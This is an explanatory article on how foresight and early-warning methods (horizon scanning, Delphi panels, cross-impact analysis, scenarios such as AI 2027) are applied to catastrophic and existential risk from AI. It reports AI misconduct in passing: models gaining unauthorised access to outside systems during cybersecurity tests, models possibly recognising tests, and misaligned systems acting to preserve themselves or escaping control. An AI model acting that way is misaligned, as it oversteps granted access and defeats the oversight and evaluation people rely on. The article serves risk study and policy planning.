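# AI as a catastrophic and existential risk in foresight and early-warning work

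## What it means to treat AI as a catastrophic risk to be foreseen

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as writing, programming, planning and research, which until recently only people could do. The most capable general-purpose systems at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies build them. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have argued that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so people trying to prevent one have no precedent to learn from. They have borrowed methods from futures researchers, who help governments and firms think through where events might lead, and from disaster agencies, which watch for floods, storms and tsunamis and warn the people in their path.

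### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Researchers set different thresholds for that scale, so an estimate of the risk means little without its threshold.

Existential risk is the chance of something worse, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect, and over how many generations) and severity (how badly they affect them). In this scheme, an existential risk would crush all, or almost all, future generations.

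Extinction is the plainest example of an existential catastrophe, but not the only one. A worldwide tyranny would also be existential if nobody could ever overthrow it, though one that fell after ten years would still be a catastrophe. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety research, lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early.

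The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk matters for warning work because people developed most safety rules by learning from a first failure. Survivors of a catastrophe can investigate it and build better defences, but after an existential catastrophe nobody is in a position to use the lesson.

People who expect catastrophe from AI mostly describe three routes to it. One is misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI system to do harm they could not have done without it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling its shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company used the prospectus to warn that criminals had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

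Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot correct or stop it. The usual explanation is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals or tendencies its developers did not want. Anthropic told investors that such a system might also act to preserve itself and do harm at scale without any person taking part.

Humans could gradually lose influence as companies, armies and public offices hand more decisions to AI systems because they are cheaper or quicker, until people can no longer follow or change how their own institutions work. This can happen without a criminal or a runaway machine. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of a small version of this, in which it could lose track of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research. It is hard to design early warnings for this risk because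 there may be no single event to warn about.

### Forecasting and foresight

A forecast gives a probability or a date for a defined event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a well-known but loose one, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan reports no date for it, and without a date nobody can check the forecast against events.

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures in order to prepare, without having to say which will occur. According to *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published for senior officials, forecasters try to predict the one correct version of the future, whereas foresight practitioners work with several plausible versions and choose them for their usefulness in testing policy.

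In a paper summarised by Häggström and Rhodes (2019) in *Guest editorial*, Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors set out several courses that civilisation could take over millions of years: a long status quo, catastrophe, radical technological transformation, expansion beyond Earth, or some mixture. They weighed how plausible each course was and asked how near-term events might affect it. Advanced AI could plausibly lead to any of these courses except perhaps the status quo. A civil servant could check whether a proposed AI law would still do its job in each, without having to predict which one will happen.

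Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to risk studies for the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited resources), counts forecasting as one class of foresight methods and expects the two to complement each other. He writes that skilled forecasters do well on yes-or-no questions over short periods, such as whether Russia or Belarus would detonate a nuclear device abroad before a set date, but show less promise on loosely worded questions that take more than a few years to settle. He adds that foresight work seldom makes predictions, so it is hard to prove wrong, and therefore hard to tell a good method from a bad one. An AI catastrophe is a difficult subject for both because it is loosely defined, unprecedented and possibly years away.

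### The four parts of a warning system

Early warning is narrower than foresight. It aims to detect signs of a coming harm in time to prevent or reduce it. The UN General Assembly adopted standard terms for this work in February 2017, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes them. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017) divides such a system into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. The whole system can fail if any one of these parts fails.

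The Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025 is a good case to follow. It struck off Russia's Pacific coast at 23:24 GMT on 29 July with a magnitude of 8.8, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific* (2025).

Knowledge of the tsunami risk had built up over decades. In the 1950s, planners rebuilt the Russian port of Severo-Kurilsk on higher ground. In 1965, Pacific states set up a shared warning system after an earthquake in Chile caused a tsunami that killed people as far away as Japan. In *The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami and the power of preparedness*, Baker, Pronina and colleagues credit such lessons with keeping the damage on the Russian coast small.

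Monitoring began with the earthquake. The British Geological Survey (BGS) explains in *Kamchatka earthquake highlights the advances in tsunami early warning systems* (2025) that warning centres look for magnitudes above roughly 7 to 8. Magnitude here is an indicator, a quantity the centres chose in advance because it should change their estimate of the risk. A trigger is a particular value that an agency ties to a stated action, such as sending an alert. Pressure sensors in the deep sea can then follow the wave and pass their readings through surface buoys to satellites. National weather centres run models on the data to decide whether to warn.

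The alert went out within ten minutes of the earthquake, and national authorities had detailed forecasts within twenty, according to the Better World Campaign, which promotes the work of the United Nations. In Severo-Kurilsk, sirens sounded and people climbed to higher ground. Baker and Katrib report in *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness* that waves of up to five metres flooded the port and the fish factory, but nobody in the town died. They say 2,700 residents of the town were evacuated, whereas Baker and colleagues give that figure for the whole Sakhalin region. Japan evacuated more than 1.9 million people.

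According to UNDRR's *Tsunami alert highlights worth of global early warning system*, the surge took about an hour to reach the Japanese coast, some 1,000 kilometres away. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of, so Japan's was that hour less the minutes before the alert. Japan's response time, the time needed to notice a warning, decide on it and put a measure into effect, had to be no longer than that. Severo-Kurilsk had only minutes. Its people survived because of decisions made years earlier about where to build, when to sound the sirens and which way to walk.

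The waves at the Japanese coast had measured 1.3 metres when the authorities lowered the threat level. If no wave had come, Japan would have moved nearly two million people for a false alarm, a warning that no harm follows. A miss, which is harm that comes without a warning, can be far worse. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami took two hours to reach India, Sri Lanka and Thailand, where around 80,000 people died. BGS thinks a working warning system could have saved many of them.

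Having a warning system does not guarantee an adequate warning. Indonesia had a tsunami warning system in 2018, when a magnitude 7.5 earthquake and the undersea landslides that followed sent a tsunami into Palu Bay, but WMO found serious gaps in both detection and communication. According to BGS, existing systems still handle tsunamis caused by landslides and volcanic eruptions poorly because they monitor for large earthquakes.

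### What would fill the four parts for AI

Capability tests, in which evaluators set a model dangerous or difficult tasks under controlled conditions, are the closest AI equivalent to a seismometer. Developers and researchers also collect incident reports, which partly serve the purpose of tsunami buoys. But unlike the sea, an AI model may change its behaviour because it is being measured. Anthropic conceded in a September draft of its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of tests significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes the company's further concern that models working on their own could do more work than human reviewers can monitor.

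For communicating warnings, UNDRR asks for an official source and a message that people can act on. AI warnings tend to lack both. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives, and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. A coastal resident who hears a siren knows to walk uphill, but it is much less clear what a reader of that news should do, or even which public office should respond.

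Developers have some capacity to respond, since they can delay a model. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that OpenAI held one back in late September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations. Capacity to deal with the aftermath seems more limited. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that, according to Anthropic, the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

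Knowledge of the risk is the weakest part of foreseeing an AI catastrophe. Tsunami planners can find out how far past waves reached. Even their knowledge has gaps. Of the Pacific countries that completed a recent assessment, only 31% study the hazard at community level, according to Baker and Katrib. For an AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to study. Bostrom argues that because humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, the chance that one of them will destroy it in the next hundred is probably small. This reasoning does not apply to new technologies, because people have no history of surviving them. He does not think this ignorance should reassure anyone, and compares it to being unable to tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, which makes the cave unsafe to enter.

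This ignorance weakens the rest of the system too. Tsunami centres trust magnitude as an indicator because large earthquakes have preceded large waves many times. People choosing an indicator for AI have to rely instead on an argument about how a catastrophe would unfold. If the argument is wrong, evaluators will watch the wrong quantity, much as a network designed around earthquakes can miss a tsunami caused by a landslide. Experts disagree about the argument, and researchers call this deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

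Some useful knowledge does not depend on a precedent. Cooke explains that disaster researchers separate the hazard from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). Nobody can measure the hazard of an AI takeover today, but an engineer can find out which hospitals would stop working if an attack disabled the software they share. Researchers can also learn from small failures, though it is an open question how much these reveal about a catastrophe. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although the company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

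### How the framing entered futures work

Scholars have long recognised that nuclear war and severe climate change could threaten civilisation, but systematic work on a wider range of dangers is more recent. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and three years later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, partly to study such risks. Häggström and Rhodes treat a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and its accompanying book, as the landmark in this work. In autumn 2017, a two-month programme in Gothenburg brought together researchers from many disciplines for daily seminars.

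Much of that work appeared in 2019 in *Existential risk to humanity*, a ten-paper special issue of Foresight, a journal of futures studies and strategy. AI was a recurring subject. Phil Torres identified three broad classes of danger: environmental degradation, the spread of powerful weapons, and a class that included machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Roman Yampolskiy searched past AI failures for lessons about future ones, which was one way to make up for the missing record. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg doubted that a very rapid machine takeover was plausible. Karin Kuhlemann objected that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from slower emergencies, a criticism people still make of this framing. The guest editors conceded that the study of existential risk was not yet a distinct academic discipline.

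By 2026 this vocabulary appeared in legal filings. Anthropic's prospectus, which US securities law requires, became public on 26 October. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with high autonomy. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words by Mills's figures, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

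This disclosure is easy to overinterpret. Companies that go public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. The sentence about humanity includes no probability or date, so it is not a forecast, and it contains no instructions, so it is not a warning in UNDRR's sense. Still, a company that hopes to profit from the technology judged either the danger serious enough, or silence about it risky enough, to disclose it to investors.

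Two arguments support treating AI as a catastrophic risk to be foreseen. One is that the risk grows faster than institutions can notice it, decide what to do and act. The other is that a harm this large deserves planning now even if it is unlikely.

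## Horizon scanning and expert panels

Futures researchers identify risks mainly through horizon scanning, which Sutherland (2011), in *Methods for identifying research priorities*, defines as a systematic search for threats and opportunities that few people yet recognise. Panels of experts then judge how likely and how serious the identified risks are. Both methods draw on what a group of people already knows or suspects, which makes them useful when there are no past cases to count but also limits what they can find.

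### How a scan works

*Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2020) describes methods ranging from software that mines online text to consultations with large groups of people, often experts. Software can process far more text than any panel can read, but people still have to decide which results matter.

In a typical expert scan, the organisers invite a couple of dozen people from different fields and ask each to submit a few candidate issues, with a paragraph of explanation and some evidence. Participants usually ask their colleagues for ideas first, so more people contribute than sit on the panel. In a scan about AI, a security researcher might suggest the issue of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) passing hidden instructions to one another. A lawyer might suggest the issue of companies signing contracts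 that no employee has read.

The organisers then circulate the full list without names, and each participant privately scores every issue for novelty, plausibility and impact. An issue is novel if few people are already working on it, so a well-known danger scores low on novelty however serious it is. An issue is plausible if someone can describe a credible way for it to come about. Impact is how much would change if the issue came about.

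How the organisers combine these scores can change the ranking. Suppose one issue scores 9 for novelty, 2 for plausibility and 9 for impact, and another scores 6 on all three. Adding the scores puts the first issue ahead, by 20 to 18, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, by 216 to 162. Adding is therefore better for organisers who want to keep strange possibilities on the list.

After a first cut, participants research issues that others submitted, then meet to discuss what they found. Someone may know that engineers have already fixed a problem, or that it is further advanced than the submitter realised. Everyone then scores the remaining issues again in private. This produces a shortlist, often of ten to twenty issues, with a short description of each. The shortlist contains no probabilities and is meant to help researchers and officials decide where to look next. CSER, the University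 of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, credits horizon scanning with influencing its report on the malicious use of AI.

### Weak signals and wild cards

Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of change. The management scholar Igor Ansoff set out the idea in 1975, after the 1973 oil crisis had caught many large firms unprepared. He argued that a firm that waits until it understands a threat well enough to plan in detail may not have time to carry out the plan. He advised managers to match their response to the strength of the signal instead. While they know only that something may be wrong, they can watch more closely and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse. They can spend heavily once they know what the threat is and what would work against it.

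The unauthorised access that Anthropic's models gained during cybersecurity tests is a reasonable example. One observer might see an early sign of systems escaping control, while another might see software that took an assigned hacking task too far. Under Ansoff's approach, a regulator would not have to settle this dispute before requiring companies to log such cases and check whether more capable models produce more of them.

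A wild card is an event that seems unlikely, would have very large effects and could come with little warning. For AI, it might be a technical advance that suddenly let small groups train dangerous models on cheap computers. Wild cards rank low in scans because they score low on plausibility, but organisers can avoid this by listing them separately. The problem with weak signals is that they often come from obscure sources, so an official who takes one seriously has little authority to cite.

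### The Delphi method

Many scans borrow their private scoring and rescoring from the Delphi method, which questions experts over several rounds without telling them who said what. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963, in which experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. As with AI catastrophe, nobody had direct data on the question.

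Beard, Rowe and Fox describe the procedure in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). Experts answer a set of questions and give reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the other experts. Exchanging reasons also removes disagreements that arise only because experts understood a question differently. If one expert counted ordinary fraud as a "cyberattack" and another did not, they can discover this in the second round and answer the same question in the third.

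Delphi cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, but the panel's first estimates range from 5% to 30% because all its members learned about the subject from the same few papers. After three rounds, their estimates might narrow to around 12%, which is still six times too high. Beard, Rowe and Fox warn that the choice of experts can bias the result in this way, and that some participants may change their answers to avoid upsetting a consensus. Stubborn members can also pull the group's estimate towards their own because the others are more willing to change theirs.

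One alternative, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), does not seek consensus. Participants discuss their differences openly, then submit final estimates anonymously for the facilitator to combine. This keeps disagreement visible but does not add knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

Beard, Rowe and Fox observed that research on AI as an existential threat relied heavily on unstructured surveys, and recommended more structured methods. A large study has since applied one such method, Delphi, to AI, although its questions were about catastrophe rather than extinction.

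### The MIT study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The core team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many of the experts are also co-authors.

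Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team recruited them through its own database, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It could track responses only for the database and the referrals, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Of all 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

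The list of risks came from an earlier review, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 categories. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert might put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 35 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The experts did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds new AI safeguards, and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. In later rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers and could read one another's comments.

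Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy, in one of eight other areas. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were as follows.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
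|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

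Experts could choose the top level on the basis of financial losses alone, so the 21.5% in the first row should not be read as the chance that AI kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The financial scale also had a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" ended, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" began. During testing, the team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some of the listed risks already cost more than that each year, but it left the upper limit of "severe" unchanged. One expert commented that it would be hard to keep losses from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year, an amount that falls in the gap if counted for one year but reaches the catastrophic level if added up over five.

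The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range of individual answers. An average of 20% could mean that everyone said 20%, or that a quarter of the panel said 65% and the rest said 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

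The averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and these volunteers rated the dangers they had chosen to specialise in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. They also mention that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths.

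The effect of mitigation is uncertain too. The team deliberately kept its description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell by ten percentage points, but the researchers cannot tell whether this was because experts thought the risk was easier to reduce or because its probability was higher to begin with.

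The 10% line also has no special status. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they also say their figures summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the scale could move a risk across the line. The figures are better evidence that specialists worry about a wide range of harms than of how often those harms will happen.

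Even the ranking is less firm than it looks. The top five risks were nearly tied, with average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When every expert picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth for severity.

### When one risk raises another

In the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advised against combining the 18 figures into one overall chance of catastrophe because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Risks interact when one event changes the chance of another.

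In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe cross-impact analysis as breaking an issue into events, then asking experts how likely the events are and how they are related. AGI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of mental tasks.

Suppose a panel estimates the chances of two events over the next five years. It gives a 20% chance that criminals steal the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. It gives a 10% chance that someone uses AI to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%.

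The facilitator then asks how likely the attack would be if the theft had already happened. The panel says 30%, because thieves could remove the model's safeguards. The chance of both events is now 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, and subtraction gives the chances of the other combinations.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| No theft | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

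The table also gives the chance of a theft given an attack. An attack has a 10% chance, and 6 of those 10 points come with a theft, so the figure is 60%, up from 20%. An attack might raise the chance of theft directly by disabling the defences that keep the weights safe. The method is especially useful for catching contradictions. If the panel had separately put the chance of a theft given an attack at 40%, its answers would contradict each other, because 0.10 × 0.40 is 4%, not 6%, and the facilitator would ask it to reconsider.

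The link between the events triples the chance that both happen. It also lowers the chance that at least one happens, from 28% to 24%, because the two disasters tend to happen together. Combining the MIT figures as if the risks were independent could therefore misstate the overall chance of catastrophe, and would probably underestimate the chance of several catastrophes at once.

The example can also help compare defences. With no theft, the chance of an attack is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If better security halves the chance of theft to 10%, the chance of an attack becomes 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 7.5%, down from 10%. But this calculation holds only if the theft helps cause the attack. If careless security across the industry leads to both, protecting the weights alone might do little to prevent the attack.

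The main drawback of cross-impact analysis is the amount of work it takes. The 24 risks in the MIT study make 276 pairs, and experts would have to guess about most of them. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI companies but only "encourage" cross-impact analysis. It probably works best for a handful of risks that people already have reason to believe are connected.

### Where scanning fails

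A scan can rank only the issues that people submit. The MIT study took its categories from published frameworks, so it could cover a danger that earlier writers had missed only if that danger fit an existing category. Among the participants who gave their region, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, although staff at these companies are often the first to see a new model behave strangely.

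An issue can also make the list but fit the scoring system poorly. The MIT list included the welfare of AI systems, meaning the possibility that people could wrong or harm them. None of the ten areas of harm covered this, and the experts struggled to rate it. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned that the low scores did not mean the issue was unimportant. Slow social harms may also be hard to rate, though less so, because it is easier to picture an attack crossing a threshold than a gradual change doing so.

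Groups also tend to return to familiar ideas. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) lists several known causes: people forget or drop ideas while waiting to speak, keep odd ones to themselves for fear of looking foolish, and get stuck on the first few suggestions. Private submission helps with the first two. Govers and colleagues also tested an AI assistant in ten workshops with 54 participants. It improved the quality of the results when teams considered a chatbot companion, but did little when they considered an AI system that allocates kidneys for transplant. That is discouraging for work on catastrophic risks, where many of the missing ideas are likely to need specialist knowledge.

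Averaging can make the problem worse. Suppose three members of a panel of twenty know of an alarming new result and give an issue 9 out of 10, while the other seventeen have never heard of it and give it 3. The issue averages 3.9 and ranks below a familiar one that everyone scores at 5. Organisers can guard against this by also discussing the issues with the widest spread of scores before making the first cut.

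Even a good list achieves little if nobody has the job of acting on it. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, complains that scanning often stops once it has supplied information, without the discussion needed to turn that information into a strategy. The MIT panel assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to AI developers and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). But "governments" doesn't identify a specific office with a budget and a deadline, and Saeri and colleagues worry that when many groups share responsibility, none of them may take it.

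Conservationists tried a practical remedy in a trial described in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*. Organisations scored 15 issues from a scan for urgency and impact, named triggers for changing their scores, and then looked at one another's responses. For eight of the 15 issues, a substantial proportion of the organisations decided to do more than they had first planned, though they may not have followed through. AI companies and regulators could run the same exercise with few resources.

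It is also hard to judge afterwards how good a scan was. According to *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, a blog post about conservation scans, some of the issues those scans list never materialise. The scanners may have misjudged them, or someone may have read the list and dealt with the problem in time.

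## Scenarios, exercises and pre-mortems

A scan produces a list of separate issues. A scenario describes how such issues might develop together, in enough detail to check whether a policy would still work. Planners usually write several, because a policy that works in only one future may fail if a different one occurs.

### Building a small set

Planners start with a focal question about the decision that the scenarios should inform. For example, a mid-sized country with no frontier AI company might ask what it should do in the next two years to limit serious harm from AI by 2032.

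The planners list the driving forces that could change the answer, such as the speed of AI progress, cooperation between the major powers, the price of computing and the ageing of the population. They look for forces that are both important and uncertain. Ageing is easy to predict, so it can go into every scenario as background. AI progress could be fast or slow, and the major powers could cooperate or not, so combining these two forces gives four scenarios.

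If AI progress is slow and the powers cooperate, they have time to agree on shared inspections of AI companies. If progress is slow but the powers are rivals, each country writes its own rules and keeps its test results secret. If progress is fast, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Cooperating powers might then let inspectors into one another's data centres, whereas rivals would press their companies to release models before anyone had finished testing them. Each full scenario would run to several pages and trace the events leading to that future.

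The planners then test every policy against every future.

| Policy | Slow, cooperative | Slow, rivalrous | Fast, cooperative | Fast, rivalrous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on inspectors under a treaty | Works | Fails: no treaty | Works if inspectors keep up | Fails: no treaty |
| Ban a fixed list of AI uses, revised every five years | Works | Works within the country | Fails: list out of date | Fails: list out of date |
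| Prepare hospitals, power and payments to run without their usual software | Works, at extra cost | Works | Works | Limits the damage |

Only the backup plans help in all four futures. They also protect against ordinary outages, so they are useful even if AI progress is slow. But they are not the best policy in every future. In the slow, cooperative one, inspections might prevent more harm for less money. Backup plans would also do little against AI systems that people could no longer control. A government worried about loss of control would have to add policies that fail in some futures, and accept that the effort might be wasted.

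The result also depends on the choice of drivers. If the planners add a third driver, whether developers publish the weights of their best models, the four futures become eight. In half of the cooperative futures, people can run a dangerous model on computers that inspectors never visit, and the treaty looks much weaker than it did in the table.

### Handling more drivers

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used morphological analysis instead of the usual four-box grid. In this method, researchers list several possible conditions for each driver, then remove combinations whose conditions contradict each other. The paper's 14 drivers had 47 conditions in total, such as fast or moderate acceleration in AI capabilities, and produced about 15 million combinations.

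There are too many combinations of conditions for anyone to read, so researchers check the conditions in pairs, of which there are only about a thousand. If two conditions cannot both hold, they discard every combination that contains both. Where both drivers have three conditions, ruling out one pair removes a ninth of all combinations, or about 1.7 million futures, even if the judgement is mistaken.

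The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used a smaller version of the method to write scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team cut an initial list of 25 drivers to nine by dropping those that mostly acted through other drivers or followed from them. The team left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI systems can work alone. Each of the nine drivers could happen or not, which gave 512 combinations.

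The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It assumed that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up AI research greatly. This assumption alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is open to doubt, since governments can start a race because they expect a breakthrough.

Next, the team grouped what remained into about ten storylines and sent drafts to 20 outside experts. The draft arms race scenario ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings. The finished set has five main scenarios: a plateau in AI progress, dominance by large companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off. In one version of the plateau, cyber incidents help cause the slowdown, so slow progress is not necessarily safe.

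CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted readers to take every one seriously. The number of scenarios does not indicate probability either. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cause no large-scale misuse. It did this to keep the set short and because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it thought the others unlikely.

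A group can describe uncertainty without telling stories by giving a range of outcomes. More than 100 experts did this in the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they thought that progress to 2030 could level off near the capabilities of the time, slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically. They said shortages of energy, chips and good training data could slow progress. Such a range gives officials a reason not to plan for only one speed, but they can't use it to test a policy because it leaves out people's decisions and reactions.

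### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027* tells one story in great detail. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, and progress accelerates sharply during 2027 while China tries to catch up. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though a small group holds most of the power.

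Writers who narrate month by month how AI accelerates research have to decide how many chips the company owns, what its staff notice and when the government steps in, details that the statement "AI may accelerate research" leaves vague. Readers can then object to a particular step. A detailed story can also suggest drivers for other people's scenarios. CFG took early ideas, including the availability of computing power and competition between organisations, from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a similar story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

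CFG's set and *AI 2027* are not independent, however. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the experts CFG consulted, and CFG used computing estimates from *AI 2027* as a benchmark for its own. If both describe a rapid take-off, their agreement may come from shared assumptions.

*AI 2027* includes enough numbers for people to compare its scenario with events. The AI Futures Project found that the indicators it could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. At that pace, an indicator predicted to rise 20 points in a year would have risen 13. The project later put the pace at about 75%, and a newer estimate ranges from 70% to 90%.

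Readers can use the pace to adjust the story's dates. An event that the story placed two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the story's pace, 32 months at 75%, and between 27 and 34 months at the newer range. The story was too fast at all of these rates, but by months or a year rather than decades, which is evidence against dismissing its account of 2025 as fantasy.

The grading provides much less evidence about the catastrophe. The adjusted dates assume a constant pace, while the story's central claim is that the pace will rise once AI systems do most AI research. Data from 2025 can't test that claim. They also can't show whether advanced systems would turn against their developers, because the story puts that later and much of it would happen out of sight. A trend can continue for two years and then slow because of an electricity shortage or speed up after a discovery.

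A single percentage also hides choices about which indicators to count and how to weigh them. The figure moved from 65% to 75% and then to a range, which is a reason to treat it as a rough estimate. The people who graded the story also wrote it. Grading CFG's scenarios this way would make even less sense, because they describe different futures and most of them must turn out wrong. A policymaker may still learn something from the wrong ones.

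### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Critics of such stories worry that adding detail makes them more convincing but less likely. Two events cannot be more probable together than either is alone, so each added detail lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance, although no single step looks far-fetched.

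People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a broader event that includes it, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), and one of their tests used 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination seemed more likely because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations.

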